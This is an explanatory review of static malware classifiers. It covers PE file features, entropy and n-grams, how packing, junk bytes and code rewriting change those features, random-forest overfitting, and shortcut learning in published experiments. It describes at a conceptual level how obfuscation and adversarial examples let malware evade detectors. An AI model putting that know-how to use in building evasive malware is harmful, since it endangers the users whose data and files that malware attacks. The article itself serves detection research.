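# Obfuscation and Static Malware Classifiers: Overfitting, Evasion and Defences

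## What do static malware classifiers read, and what does obfuscation change?

Malware is software meant to do harm, such as by stealing passwords or locking a victim's files for ransom. Antivirus products have traditionally recognised it by signatures, which are patterns of bytes from known samples, but a signature fails once those bytes change. A static malware classifier is a statistical model that engineers train on many files labelled malicious or benign. It then estimates which label fits a new file from the file's contents alone. Obfuscation changes a program's form to hide its content while keeping its behaviour. This makes malware harder to classify because the classifier's input is the program's form, not the behaviour that makes it harmful.

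Static analysis examines a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program, usually in an isolated test machine (a sandbox), and records what it does, such as which files it opens and which servers it contacts. This shows more clearly what the program does, but *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) lists several drawbacks. A sandbox takes a lot of computing power and may not resemble the machine that the malware targets, and malware often checks its surroundings and stays inactive when it detects a test. The paper also cites a volume of more than 680,000 new files a day at VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with dozens of antivirus products. Static analysis is appealing at that volume because it never has to start the program.

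### The parts of a Windows program

Most of the research concerns Windows, whose programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 30 detectors, describes the layout of a PE file. The file starts with a DOS header, kept only for compatibility. The PE header and the "optional" header come next and hold the settings Windows needs to load the program. A section table then gives the location of each section. The sections hold the program's content, with compiled code in one, initial values of variables in another, and icons and other resources in a third. Any bytes after the last section form the overlay, which the Windows loader ignores but the program can read once it is running.

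Two smaller parts of the file, the import table and the Rich Header, matter a good deal to classifiers. The import table lists the functions the program uses from shared Windows libraries (DLLs), which gives a rough idea of what the program can do. The Rich Header is an undocumented block in which Microsoft's build tools record the compiler and components used to build the file. It does not affect what the program does.

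### From bytes to a list of numbers

A static feature is a measurement taken from a file without running it, and a feature vector is the list of such measurements for one file. For example, a 300-kilobyte program might pose as a document viewer, collect the passwords saved in the victim's browser and send them to a server. To build its feature vector, software copies sizes and flags from the file's headers, records each section's name, size and permissions, and sets a 1 for every library and function the program imports.

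It also measures entropy, or how random the bytes look. If $p_i$ is the share of bytes with value $i$, the entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which is 0 bits when all bytes are the same and 8 bits when all 256 values are equally common. Ordinary compiled code scores well below 8 bits, while compressed or encrypted data comes close to it. *ViPER* (Qaiser, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2007 paper as the source of the rule of thumb that a section above 7 bits is packed or encrypted, and adds that the rule raises many false alarms because installers and media files score just as high.

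Other features come from the raw content. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive bytes or machine instructions. For instructions, researchers usually keep only the opcode, the part that names the operation (move, add, jump). In a sample of 1,000 programs, Aghakhani and colleagues counted more than a billion distinct six-byte sequences, 99.99% of which occurred in ten or fewer files. They discarded every sequence found in 1% of the files or fewer, which left 204,502, and then kept the 13,000 whose presence or absence was most informative about the label.

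They treated printable strings in the same way, dropping any that appeared in less than 0.4% of the files. The imaginary password thief's server address, which an analyst would look for first, occurs in hardly any other file and so never becomes a feature. The filter keeps content that many files share, much of which comes from common tools and libraries.

The public EMBER dataset has a more compact, widely used standard feature set. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version of this feature set, which turns each file into 2,568 numbers. They include the frequencies of byte values, 76 string patterns (such as web addresses), details of the file's digital signature, and 88 features for the errors and warnings that arise when software parses the file. The warnings are included because malicious files often fail to parse cleanly, especially after packing. Some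 newer detectors skip the features and feed the raw bytes to a neural network.

### From numbers to a verdict

A decision tree sorts files with a series of tests, each on a single feature. To grow one, an algorithm tries many features and cut-off values, keeps the test that best separates malicious from benign training files, and repeats the search within each resulting group. Suppose a tree first tests whether any section's entropy exceeds 7. The password thief's highest value is 6.3, so it takes the "no" branch. The next two tests are whether the program imports a function for decrypting stored data, which it does, and whether it has a valid signature, which it doesn't. It ends up in a final group, or leaf, where 92 of 100 training files were malicious, so the tree returns 0.92.

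A single tree is unstable because small changes in the training data can alter its questions from the top down. A random forest combines many trees, each grown on a resampled version of the dataset, with only a random subset of the features considered at each split. Its score is the average of the trees' answers or the share of their votes. Gradient-boosted trees are built in sequence. Each new tree $h_m$ fits the errors left by the earlier ones, and the model adds a small multiple of it to the running total: $F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \eta\,h_m(x)$, where $x$ is the feature vector and $\eta$ the step size. Aghakhani and colleagues also tried support vector machines and neural networks and saw similar patterns. They reported the random forest because it did best in most experiments and was easier to interpret.

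The classifier flags a file as malicious when its score crosses a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also flags more benign files. The false positive rate is the share of benign files flagged as malicious, and the false negative rate is the share of malicious files missed. Joyce and colleagues trained a model of 500 boosted trees on 2.6 million files, most of them Windows programs, and tested it on files from the following twelve weeks. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the model caught 94.48% of the malware, a false negative rate of about 5.5%. The test set held 303,000 benign files, so the model raised about 3,000 false alarms. *Exploring the Long Tail of (Malicious) Software Downloads* (Rahbarinia, Balduzzi and Perdisci, 2017) reports that the antivirus industry commonly works to a false positive rate of 0.1%.

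### What packing, rewriting and junk do to the numbers

Packing means compressing or encrypting a program and attaching a routine that restores it at run time. Tools that do this are called packers, and UPX is the best known. In the simplest case, the packed file contains a new header, one or more sections of compressed data and the short restoring routine. When the user starts the file, the routine rebuilds the original program in memory and passes control to it. On a six-step scale that Aghakhani and colleagues adopt from earlier work, the most complex packers never expose more than one fragment of the original code in memory at a time. A related technique translates the code into a private format that only a special virtual machine can run. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020), part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods, groups this technique with packing.

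The table shows how a simple packer changes the password thief. The file and its values are invented, but the families and their sizes come from Aghakhani and colleagues.

| Feature family (number of features) | Original file | After simple packing |
|---|---|---|
| PE headers (28) | Execution starts in the code section | Execution starts in the restoring routine |
| PE sections (570) | Highest entropy 6.3 bits | One large section at 7.9 bits |
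| DLL imports (4,305) | Five libraries | Often the same five |
| API imports (19,168) | 90 functions | A handful |
| Rich Header (66) | Record of the author's compiler | Same record, or none, depending on the packer |
| Byte n-grams (13,000) | Sequences from the program's code and data | Sequences from the restoring routine, plus near-random bytes |
| Opcode n-grams (2,500) | The program's own instruction patterns | The routine's patterns, plus compressed data misread as instructions |
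| Strings (16,900) | File paths, messages, function names | Few readable strings |
| Whole file (2) | 300 KB, 6.1 bits | 130 KB, 7.8 bits |

A packed file still carries traces of the original. When Aghakhani and colleagues ran their collection through nine commercial and free packers, five always kept the Rich Header, and the other four removed it from 70 to 80% of the files. UPX leaves one imported function for each library. Most of the packers also preserved the headers of any .CAB archives (a Windows compression format) stored among a program's resources. A classifier's input from a packed file is therefore a mixture of remnants of the program, marks of the packer, and bytes that look random.

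Rewriting the code has a narrower effect. An obfuscator replaces instructions with others that have the same result, or adds instructions that have no effect. This changes the password thief's opcode n-grams most, along with the byte n-grams inside its code. Its imports, strings and Rich Header stay the same unless the author disguises those as well.

Junk bytes have no effect on what a program does, but which features they change depends on where they are placed. MITRE separates junk code, which is mixed in with the real instructions and makes them harder to read, from binary padding, which enlarges the file with meaningless data. Padding in the overlay leaves the sections, imports and Rich Header alone, but it changes the file's size, its checksum and every feature measured as a proportion of the whole file. If the 300-kilobyte file gains 300 kilobytes of one repeated byte, its overall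 entropy drops from 6.1 bits to about 4, although its instructions are unchanged. For features that record only whether a string or n-gram is present, extra bytes can only change "absent" to "present".

### Noise, artifacts and what a classifier can learn from them

In this field, random noise is obfuscated or junk content that differs from file to file and has no stable relation to the label. A tool artifact is a mark that a packer, compiler or signing tool leaves in many files, and it may correlate with the label without reflecting behaviour. Aghakhani and colleagues built a packer whose output contains both. It encrypts a program under a random key and stores the result in the overlay of a new file. Everything outside the overlay is identical in every file the packer produces, so it is purely artifact. The encrypted bytes are noise, but their high entropy is also an artifact because it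 marks the packer's output as consistently as a section name would.

Noise tends to cause overfitting, while tool artifacts tend to cause shortcut learning. An overfitted classifier has learned chance patterns in its training sample, so it is less accurate on new files from the same source. Among a billion byte sequences, some will match the labels by chance, though averaging across the trees of a forest gives some protection. A classifier that has learned a shortcut relies on a cue, usually a tool artifact, that predicts the label in the training and test data but fails when conditions change. Testing on held-back data reveals overfitting because the score falls, but it does not reveal a shortcut because the held-back files contain the cue too. *Beyond the Wrapper* (Mohammed and Zhang, 2026) identifies one source of such cues, which is that packed malware heavily outnumbers packed benign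 software in the usual datasets. A classifier trained on them can easily treat packing itself as a sign of malware.

Attackers can also deliberately cause a classifier to make mistakes. An adversarial example is a malicious file altered so that the classifier labels it benign while it still works. Research on such files distinguishes two settings. In feature space, the experimenter alters the numbers the classifier receives, and can set features such as entropy and imports to any values. In problem space, the experimenter must alter a real file and keep it working. Features in a real file depend on one another. Adding an import, for example, lengthens a table, which changes a section's size and entropy. Altering a program can also break it. Petite, one of the nine packers that Aghakhani and colleagues used, failed on most programs with a graphical interface. Even among the files that seemed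 to be properly packed, only 94.56% showed the original behaviour. An attack that succeeds only in feature space may therefore correspond to no working malware.

Concept drift, a change over time in the files a detector scans, makes its training data out of date and can reduce its accuracy even when no one attacks it. New malware families appear, developers move to new compilers, and the mix of benign software shifts. For this reason, Joyce and colleagues collected files week by week for 64 weeks, using the first 52 weeks for training and the last 12 for testing. A random split would have put files from the same weeks in both the training and test sets.

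### Packing is common in benign software

Software companies pack their products to protect intellectual property and prevent licence abuse, and installers routinely compress their contents. Rahbarinia and colleagues analysed data from the antivirus company Trend Micro on about three million downloads between January and August 2014, and found known packers in 58% of the malicious files and 54% of the benign ones. Of the 69 packers they identified, 35 appeared in both groups. A few, including NSPack and Themida, appeared only on malware.

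Aghakhani and colleagues also report figures for files that a security vendor received from customers between the second quarter of 2015 and the end of 2018. They found that 75% of the malicious files and up to 50% of the benign ones were packed, and they call these lower bounds. The gap between the two rates is wider than in 2014, but a rule that treated every packed file as malware would still have misclassified up to half of the benign files.

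These numbers depend heavily on the counting method. The 2014 study could not label 83% of its files, and it counted only packers that its tools recognised. Its list of packers also includes INNO, which makes installers. More recently, Qaiser and colleagues found that 76.20% of 100,000 malicious and 73.08% of 100,000 benign Windows files were packed, but their detection tool also counts installers and they give no dates for the files. In EMBER2024, only about 99,000 files, roughly 6% of the malware, are tagged with a packer's name. Those tags come from the names that antivirus products give to files, which often omit the packer.

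*MALET &amp; Katalina* (2026), a study of macOS malware, found packing in just 1.36% of malicious samples. All of these used UPX, and none used the heavier commercial tools common on Windows. UPX hardly ever appeared outside malware in that collection, so its presence there is a useful hint that a file is malicious, though the same hint is weak on Windows.

### Limits in principle

No static detector can be perfect. Cohen (1984) proved this in *Cure of Computer Viruses* for viruses, which he treated as programs that spread by inserting copies of themselves into other programs. If a procedure could always tell correctly whether a program was a virus, someone could write a program that runs this procedure on itself and infects other files only if the answer is "not a virus". Either answer would be wrong, so no such procedure can exist. Cohen showed by a similar argument that no procedure can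 always tell whether two evolved versions of a program are equivalent. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur, in a review of such results, also list detecting unpacking as undecidable.

The theorem rules out a detector that is right about every possible program, but it sets no minimum error rate for the programs people actually encounter. Cohen noted that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus, although a suitable virus can also evade any particular scheme. He suggested accepting some false alarms and some misses in return for catching many viruses, as every classifier now does. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) makes a similar argument, that the theoretical limit does not make detection hopeless in practice.

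*Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) makes a narrower argument, about detectors that try to work out what a program's instructions mean. Ordinary rewriting does not easily fool these detectors. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda hid the constants that a program relies on, such as the address of its next instruction, behind calculations that always give the same result when the program runs but are very hard to resolve by reading the code. In one version, working out the exact value means solving an NP-hard logic problem, a kind for which no efficient general method is known. Programs rewritten this way evaded the detectors and still ran. They concluded that static analysis alone might no longer be enough and that dynamic analysis is a necessary complement, because it observes the instructions a program actually executes.

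Their hardness result applies to exact analysis of the code. A random forest that counts opcodes does not recover the hidden value, so the difficulty of recovering it does not directly affect the forest. Obfuscation instead removes the instruction patterns the forest was trained on and adds the obfuscator's own, which may be just as easy to recognise and may also appear in benign software.

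## How can meaningless features make a random forest overfit?

Obfuscation and junk content add features to a malware dataset without adding information about what the programs do. These meaningless features make individual splits in a random forest's trees worse, and averaging over the trees only partly corrects for this. A random forest can therefore overfit, despite its reputation for never doing so. It still copes with such features better than a single decision tree, and growing more trees does not make it overfit.

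### More trees do no harm

Averaging helps because different trees make different errors. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009), in *Random Forests*, a chapter of their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, give the variance of an average of $B$ trees as

$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\,\sigma^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one tree's prediction across different training samples, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two trees' predictions. Adding trees shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first. Hastie and colleagues report that $\rho$ is typically 0.05 or lower. If $\rho$ is 0.05, a forest of 50 trees, the size Aghakhani and colleagues used, has 6.9% of a single tree's variance. A forest of 500 has 5.2%, and adding more trees can't bring it below 5%.

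The score therefore settles down as the forest grows, but it can settle on a poor answer. Hastie and colleagues warn that the average of fully grown trees can be "too rich a model". Aghakhani and colleagues used trees of this kind in the malware study, with no limit on depth and leaves that could hold a single file. Each such tree gives the right label to every file in its own resample. Any given file has about a 63% chance of being in a resample, as Mentch and Zhou (2019) point out in *Randomization as Regularization*, so most trees have fitted it exactly and the majority vote on training files is nearly always correct. This would be true even if the labels had been assigned at random, so high accuracy on the training files is no evidence that a forest has learned anything.

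The files that a tree's resample leaves out give a fairer test. Hastie and colleagues show that the error on these "out-of-bag" files is almost identical to the error from cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. They also report that fully grown trees seldom increase the error much in practice, and that classification forests rarely show this kind of overfitting, because a majority vote is correct as long as more than half the trees are right. A malware detector probably has less of this protection, because its threshold is usually set for a false positive rate of 1% or 0.1%, so its results depend on the exact scores of the few benign files that look most suspicious.

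### Irrelevant features dilute each split

Before each split, the algorithm draws $m$ of the $p$ features at random and keeps the best test it can build from them. For classification, $m$ is usually the square root of $p$, rounded down. Suppose $r$ of the features are relevant, meaning that they help to predict the label. The chance that the draw contains at least one of them is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{p-r}{m}}{\binom{p}{m}}$$

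The denominator counts all the possible draws, and the numerator counts those that miss every relevant feature.

Hastie and colleagues tested what happens as this chance falls. They generated artificial data in which two features determined the class and the rest were noise. For each setting, they trained on 300 cases and tested on 500, and repeated this 50 times.

| Noise features added to 2 relevant ones | Features drawn per split | Chance of drawing a relevant one |
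|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 52% |
| 25 | 5 | 34% |
| 50 | 7 | 25% |
| 100 | 10 | 19% |
| 150 | 12 | 15% |

The forest's error rose with the number of noise features, and so did the gap between it and gradient-boosted trees, which consider every feature at every split. The number of relevant features also made a large difference. With six relevant features among 100 noise features, each split has a 46% chance of considering at least one relevant feature, and the forest did no worse than boosting.

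The feature set of Aghakhani and colleagues is far larger, with $p$ = 56,543 and $m$ = 237. Nobody knows how many of those features are relevant, so $r$ = 50 is only an illustration. The formula then gives about 19%, so about four splits in five have only irrelevant features to choose from. If junk features double $p$, $m$ rises to 336 and the chance drops to about 14%. The decline is gradual because $m$ grows along with $p$. When the chance is small, it is roughly $r/\sqrt{p}$, so the number of features must quadruple to halve the chance.

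The dilution happens when engineers build the feature list from files that contain junk. They fix this list when they train the model, so junk bytes in a newly scanned file do not enlarge $p$ and can only change the values of features already on the list.

A tree also has more than one chance to split on a relevant feature. In the 19% example, the probability that at least one of ten successive splits has a relevant feature to choose from is 88%. But each useless split divides the training files between two branches, so later splits have fewer files. Some experiments in the malware study used 6,154 training files, and ten successive even splits would leave about six in each branch.

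### Chance patterns in small groups

When a draw contains no relevant feature, the algorithm still splits the group, using whichever irrelevant feature happens to separate the training files best. In a small group, an irrelevant feature can easily match the labels by chance.

As a second example, suppose a tree node holds ten files, five malicious and five benign. Each feature drawn for the split is a random yes/no value, equally likely to be either, and independent of the label and the other features. Such a feature can take 1,024 patterns of values across the ten files, two of which separate the classes perfectly. One feature therefore does so with probability 1/512, and at least one of 237 does so with probability $1 - (511/512)^{237}$, or about 37%. With 336 features drawn, the probability is 48%.

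Group size matters even more. With three files of each class, at least one of 237 random features is almost certain (99.9%) to separate the classes perfectly. With ten of each, the probability is about 0.05%. Such chance splits therefore cause overfitting mostly near the bottom of deep trees, where few files are left.

Assuming that features are independent overstates the probability of a perfect split by chance, because real features overlap and 237 of them amount to fewer separate attempts. Assuming that yes and no are equally likely also overstates it. Most n-grams are rare, and a random feature present in 10% of files separates the ten files perfectly only about once in 85,000 tries. Numerical features such as sizes and entropies make a chance split more likely, because the algorithm can choose any cut-off. A random number splits the same ten files perfectly with probability 1/126.

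After a lucky split, both leaves are pure, so the tree returns a score of 0 or 1 where the evidence supports only 0.5. A new file ends up in one leaf or the other more or less at random. In a single tree, this overfitting directly causes errors.

### What averaging can and cannot cancel

In a forest, most of these errors cancel. Each tree has a different resample, places the new file in a different small group and draws different features, so its chance split shifts the file's score in a direction unrelated to the other trees. Over many trees the scores average close to 0.5, which is the right answer when the features carry no information about the file's class. This part of the variance falls as $B$ grows.

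Sometimes an irrelevant feature happens to match the labels across thousands of training files. Most resamples then contain the same coincidence, and many trees use it. These trees make correlated errors, and adding more trees does not reduce the resulting $\rho\sigma^2$ term.

Unlike a chance pattern, a tool artifact recurs across training sets drawn from the same source. For example, a packer may be common in malware and rare in benign files in all of them. Trees that rely on the packer therefore give nearly the same predictions whichever set they are trained on, so averaging has little variance to remove. When the forest later classifies benign files that use the packer, those trees mislabel them as malware together.

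The split formula shows why nearly every tree finds such an artifact. It counts a feature as "relevant" if it predicts the label, whether or not it reflects behaviour. A packer can leave its mark on many features at once, including section names, header values and every n-gram in its restoring routine. If it marked 500 of the 56,543 features, again an invented number, 88% of splits would have at least one of them among their candidate features, compared with 19% for the 50 genuinely useful features in the earlier example. Aghakhani and colleagues found that forests do learn to recognise packers in this way when the training data make it possible.

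### When does drawing features at random help?

Random forests differ from bagging, an older method, by drawing a random subset of the features at each split. Bagging resamples the data in the same way but lets every tree consider all the features at every split. Bagging might be safer if irrelevant features make random draws wasteful, but researchers disagree about when it is.

The random draw of features at each split was originally meant to make the trees less alike, which lowers their correlation $\rho$. On a set of spam emails, Hastie and colleagues measured an error of 4.88% for a random forest and 5.4% for bagging, a statistically significant difference. Boosting had an error of 4.5%.

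Another explanation, from Mentch and Zhou, is that the random draw of features acts as regularisation, meaning a restriction that stops a model from following its training data too closely. In their experiments, drawing fewer features gave the forest fewer degrees of freedom, a measure of how flexibly a model can fit its data, much as an explicit penalty does in regression. This helps when the signal is weak relative to the random variation in the outcome. When the signal is strong, the restriction mostly hurts, and bagging can do better. They think forests do well on real problems because real data are noisy.

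In *When do Random Forests work?*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) kept the signal-to-noise ratio of simulated data at a moderate level and varied other properties of the data. When they added irrelevant features, bagging tended to beat the forest. They attribute this to the forest's random draw of features, which almost always lowers variance and raises bias, the systematic error that remains after averaging over many training samples. With many irrelevant features, bias makes up most of the total error, so the increase in bias outweighs the drop in variance. When features were correlated, variance dominated instead, and forests tended to beat bagging even with irrelevant features present.

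Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "noise". Mentch and Zhou mean randomness in the outcome, which in malware data corresponds to wrong or debatable labels. Revelas and colleagues varied the number of features unrelated to the outcome, which corresponds to junk content. A dataset of obfuscated programs contains plenty of both, so neither result alone is enough to predict which method would do better on it.

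Correlation between features probably favours random forests. A string of 20 bytes produces 15 overlapping 6-grams, which appear and disappear together, so useful information tends to be repeated across features and a random draw is less likely to miss it. The same repetition makes tool artifacts easier to find. The advantage for forests may not carry over fully to malware detection, because Revelas and colleagues simulated the prediction of a number, scored by squared error, while a malware detector chooses between two labels. The random forest also led in the experiments of Aghakhani and colleagues, but they do not name bagging among the alternatives, so the lead does not isolate the effect of the random draw.

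If a feature is independent of the label in every subgroup of files, then with unlimited data, splitting on it would not improve the separation of the classes at any point in any tree, and its measured importance in the forest would be zero. All the harm from irrelevant features therefore comes from finite samples. The ten-file example shows how small the sample can become at the bottom of a tree, even when the tree was trained on millions of files.

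### Why byte n-grams are exposed

Byte n-grams produce more meaningless features than any other family because there are so many possible sequences. Aghakhani and colleagues counted more than a billion distinct 6-grams in 1,000 files, nearly all of them rare.

Raff, Zak and colleagues (2016), in *An Investigation of Byte N-Gram Features for Malware Classification*, counted byte n-grams in 400,000 programs. They found almost 36 billion distinct 6-grams, of which 87.72% occurred in only one file and 97.58% in ten or fewer. They also found 4,289,759,510 distinct 4-grams, which is 99.9% of all possible 4-grams. They estimate that each new program adds thousands or tens of thousands of n-grams that no earlier file contained. The number of features therefore always exceeds the number of files, however many are collected, and models often overfit when they have more features than training examples.

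Practitioners deal with this by discarding rare sequences, which removes most of the random noise. Two encrypted files of 300 kilobytes each have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of sharing even one 6-gram by coincidence, so encrypted content cannot pass a filter that keeps only sequences found in at least 1% of files. The filter still keeps tool artifacts, such as the restoring routines of popular packers, because many files share them.

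The floor doesn't remove all the useless features, either. In the 400,000 files, a 1% floor left just under 1.6 million 6-grams, about four times the number of files. Raff and colleagues thought this many features would strongly encourage overfitting, so they cut the list to 200,000. Most earlier studies had kept between a few hundred and a thousand.

### Choosing features before splitting the data

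The second cut usually uses the labels. Researchers rank the surviving n-grams by information gain, which measures how much knowing whether a file contains an n-gram reduces uncertainty about the file's label, and keep the highest-ranked ones. If they do this with all the files before setting some aside for testing, the test labels will have influenced which features they chose.

In a dataset of 1,000 files, half of them malicious, an n-gram unrelated to malice might occur in 11 files, just above a 1% floor. The chance that all 11 belong to the same class is about 1 in 1,000, but 204,502 sequences survived the frequency filter of Aghakhani and colleagues. If all of them were of this kind, about 200 would occur in only one class by chance. Ranking on all the files, including the test files, favours these sequences. Any test file that contains one will then belong to the class the sequence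 predicts, because that file's label helped select the sequence. If the ranking had used only the training files, the sequences it favoured by chance would have predicted the wrong class for about half of the test files containing them.

Stanford's *K-fold cross-validation* has a teaching example with the same structure. Someone uses all 200 patients to pick the 20 genes most strongly linked to cancer out of 1,000, then cross-validates a model built on those 20. Even if no gene were linked to cancer, about 20 of the 1,000 would pass a significance test at the 2% level.

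The bias can be very large. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* describes analyses with fewer than 100 samples and 2,000 to 7,000 features, in which cross-validation after feature selection gave error rates close to zero. On samples not used in the selection, the error was 15 to 20% higher. In the most extreme case, the procedure still gave zero error after the researchers scrambled the labels, which left nothing to learn.

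Malware datasets are much bigger, and most of the lucky sequences should disappear as the number of files grows, so the effect is probably smaller there, though not always negligible. Aghakhani and colleagues picked one list of 56,543 features before splitting the files at random five times for each experiment, so test files could influence the list. A classifier that had scored slightly above chance on fully encrypted programs dropped to exactly chance when they removed file size and entropy and repeated the selection on a balanced set of those programs. They blame the earlier score on the surplus of malware in the original selection.

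It is disputed whether a filter that ignores the labels can safely be applied before test samples are held out. *The Elements of Statistical Learning* advises leaving samples out before any selection step, except for screening that does not use the labels. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) quotes this advice and challenges the exception. A frequency cut-off for n-grams is this kind of screening. If the test files are included when it is applied, they affect which sequences are common enough to keep, so the list may suit them slightly better than files collected later.

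A simple way to avoid the worst of the problem is to make the first cut without looking at the labels. Raff and colleagues compared nine ways of cutting the list of n-grams to 200,000 and found that keeping the most frequent ones gave the best cross-validated accuracy, 96.6% against 95.2% for information gain. A logistic regression then did the rest of the selection, using a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. Because that selection is part of training, cross-validation repeats it without the held-back files.

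### What n-gram models learned

Raff and colleagues used this method to try to explain why so many papers had reported accuracies of 95% or better for byte n-grams. They built two collections of files. Group A followed common practice, combining malware from a public archive with benign files taken mostly from Windows installations. Group B came from an industry partner and was meant to resemble the files on ordinary desktop computers, excluding Microsoft's own programs. They tested each model on new files from both groups and on Open Malware, a separate public collection that contains only malware.

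The table gives their results for 6-grams. The last row shows their replication of an influential earlier method by Kolter and Maloof, which trains boosted decision trees on 500 n-grams.

| Training data and model | Accuracy on group A test files | Accuracy on group B test files | Share of Open Malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, penalised regression | 99.7% | 68.1% | 96.9% |
| Group B, penalised regression | 87.3% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
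| Group B, boosted trees | 72.8% | 85.5% | 49.5% |

The model trained on group A looked almost perfect until it was tested on benign files from other sources. Raff and colleagues concluded that it had learned to recognise Windows files and treated everything else as malware. That would explain its success on Open Malware, which contains nothing from Microsoft. It also wrongly flagged 39% of the benign files from two collections of programming tools and 43% of those from a freeware site, although these files had been in its training data. The strongest features were fragments of the publisher's name in Microsoft's files, and ten 6-grams were enough for 91% accuracy. Raff and colleagues call this overfitting, but shortcut learning describes it better, because testing on new files of the same kind did not reveal the problem.

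Group B shows overfitting in the strict sense. Models based on 4-grams reached 97.4% in cross-validation but only about 90% on the partner's separate test files, while models based on 6-grams reached 95.6% and 94.5%. Shorter sequences match by accident more often, so in theory they should produce a larger gap.

The boosted trees did worse than the linear model on all three tests. Raff and colleagues suggest that 500 features were too few and that a more flexible model has more room to overfit. The comparison does not show how much each explanation contributed, and boosted trees are not a random forest, but the result does suggest that tree models are not especially resistant to overfitting on this kind of data.

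To see what the group B model had learned, the researchers joined overlapping n-grams into longer runs of bytes. Of these runs, 16.8% were readable text, often the names of imported functions or sections. Another 43.0% were patterns of at most two different digits, such as long stretches of padding, which appear in both benign and malicious files. The researchers could not interpret most of the remaining 40.2%. In the split formula, the padding patterns are irrelevant features that passed the frequency filter, and the researchers expect them to act as noise on new data. Changing how they counted or weighted the n-grams could replace up to half of the features the model selected, with no visible effect on accuracy.

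In *What Can N-Grams Learn for Malware Detection?*, part of the team (Zak, Raff and Nicholas) then tested whether n-gram models could learn anything from a program's code. They trained separate models on the headers, imports, data and code of the group B files. The code model reached 88.1% accuracy on group B's test files, compared with 92.5% for whole files. Combining all four models gave lower accuracy than using whole files, and the researchers infer that the code n-grams mostly duplicated information from the imports and headers.

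Sequences of disassembled instructions did worse, although they ought to be closer to behaviour. Models that used only instruction names scored up to 77.8% on group B, but their AUC on group A was below 50%. AUC is the probability that a random malicious file gets a higher score than a random benign one, so these models ranked group A files worse than chance. Recording which machine-code variant of each instruction a program used raised the AUC on group A by at least 25 points, though Zak and colleagues still saw considerable overfitting.

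Later work is more favourable to n-grams. *Multifamily Malware Models* (2022) argues that combining many unrelated malware samples blurs an already vague boundary, and that n-grams may distinguish well-defined malware families more reliably. *KiloGrams* (2019) found that 8-grams continued to work well over three years of change in malware. It also got useful accuracy from sequences of 1,024 bytes. Programs seldom share a sequence that long unless someone has copied it, so those models were presumably recognising reused content.

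The most practical counterexample is a detector that US government agencies have used for several years. Raff, Curtin and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Zipf-Gramming* as a small, fast first filter that uses 6- to 8-grams to pick out files for closer inspection. It uses the same method, a penalised linear model trained on frequent n-grams. A faster way of counting n-grams let them train it on far more files, and its AUC on new malware improved by up to 30%. In the 2016 study, increasing the training set from about 77,000 files to 400,000 had raised accuracy on the other group's files by less than three points. The newer evaluation splits the data by date, so at least part of the improvement may come from training on more recent malware.

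## Do classifiers learn malicious behaviour or signs of packing?

Classifiers learn to recognise packing whenever it separates the malicious training files from the benign ones. When it doesn't, they rely mostly on other traces of how a file was built. Raff and colleagues had already found n-gram models that looked accurate because they recognised one publisher's files. Aghakhani and colleagues looked for a similar failure with packers by controlling how many packed files each class contained and which tools had packed them.

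### A dataset with known packing

Such experiments need every file labelled as malicious or benign and as packed or unpacked. Aghakhani and colleagues began with 85,984 Windows programs, 29,573 from an antivirus vendor and 56,411 from EMBER. They determined which were malicious by comparing the vendor's verdict, EMBER's label where there was one, and the majority vote of seven antivirus engines on VirusTotal. They discarded 4,113 files on which these sources disagreed.

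It is harder to establish whether a file is packed. PEiD, a popular tool that looks for the signatures of known packers, misses about 30% of packed files. The researchers therefore also ran every program in the vendor's sandbox, which detects when a program writes code to memory and then runs it. They also used a second system built for studying packers. They counted a file as packed if any of these methods detected packing, and discarded another 6,898 files that only rules of thumb had marked as possibly packed.

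During data cleaning, the researchers found 5,752 malicious files in which no method detected packing. They examined 20 of these by hand, found unpacking code in 18, and discarded the whole group. All the malware in their experiments is therefore packed, so the experiments cannot show how well a classifier detects unpacked malware. It also makes the absence of packing a perfect sign of a benign file throughout the data.

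The resulting "wild" dataset has 50,724 files: 4,396 unpacked benign, 12,647 packed benign and 33,681 packed malicious. The researchers built a second dataset in the laboratory by running all of these files through nine packers and their own encrypting packer. Not every packer worked on every file, and the result was 341,444 packed programs. Experiments I to V leave out the 50,723 that came from the researchers' own packer. The other 290,721 consist of 91,987 benign and 198,734 malicious files, and the researchers know which tool packed each one.

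They report results for a random forest that uses all 56,543 features. In most experiments they trained it on 70% of the selected files and tested it on the rest, with equal numbers of benign and malicious files in each part. They repeated each experiment on five random splits and averaged the results.

### Training without packed benign files

In Experiment I, the researchers trained the forest on 3,956 unpacked benign files and 3,956 packed malicious files from the wild dataset. They then tested it on three groups of unseen files.

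| Test files | Present in training? | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 440 unpacked benign | Yes, same kind of file | 2.64% flagged as malicious |
| 440 packed malicious | Yes, same kind of file | 3.82% missed |
| 12,647 packed benign | No | 23.40% flagged as malicious |

The third row amounts to about 2,960 false alarms on legitimate software, although the classifier looks good in the first two rows.

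Overfitting cannot explain the third row, because it would also show up in the first two. The pattern fits shortcut learning, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates with a toy example. A neural network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing when the shapes moved to other corners, because it had learned their positions.

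Experiment I has the same structure. The forest's fully grown trees fit the training files almost perfectly, so overfitting can account for at most the error of about 3% on test files like those in the training set. The false positive rate is 21 points higher on packed benign files, which the training set lacks. Cross-validation and the forest's out-of-bag error would not have revealed this increase, because both test only on files from the training set.

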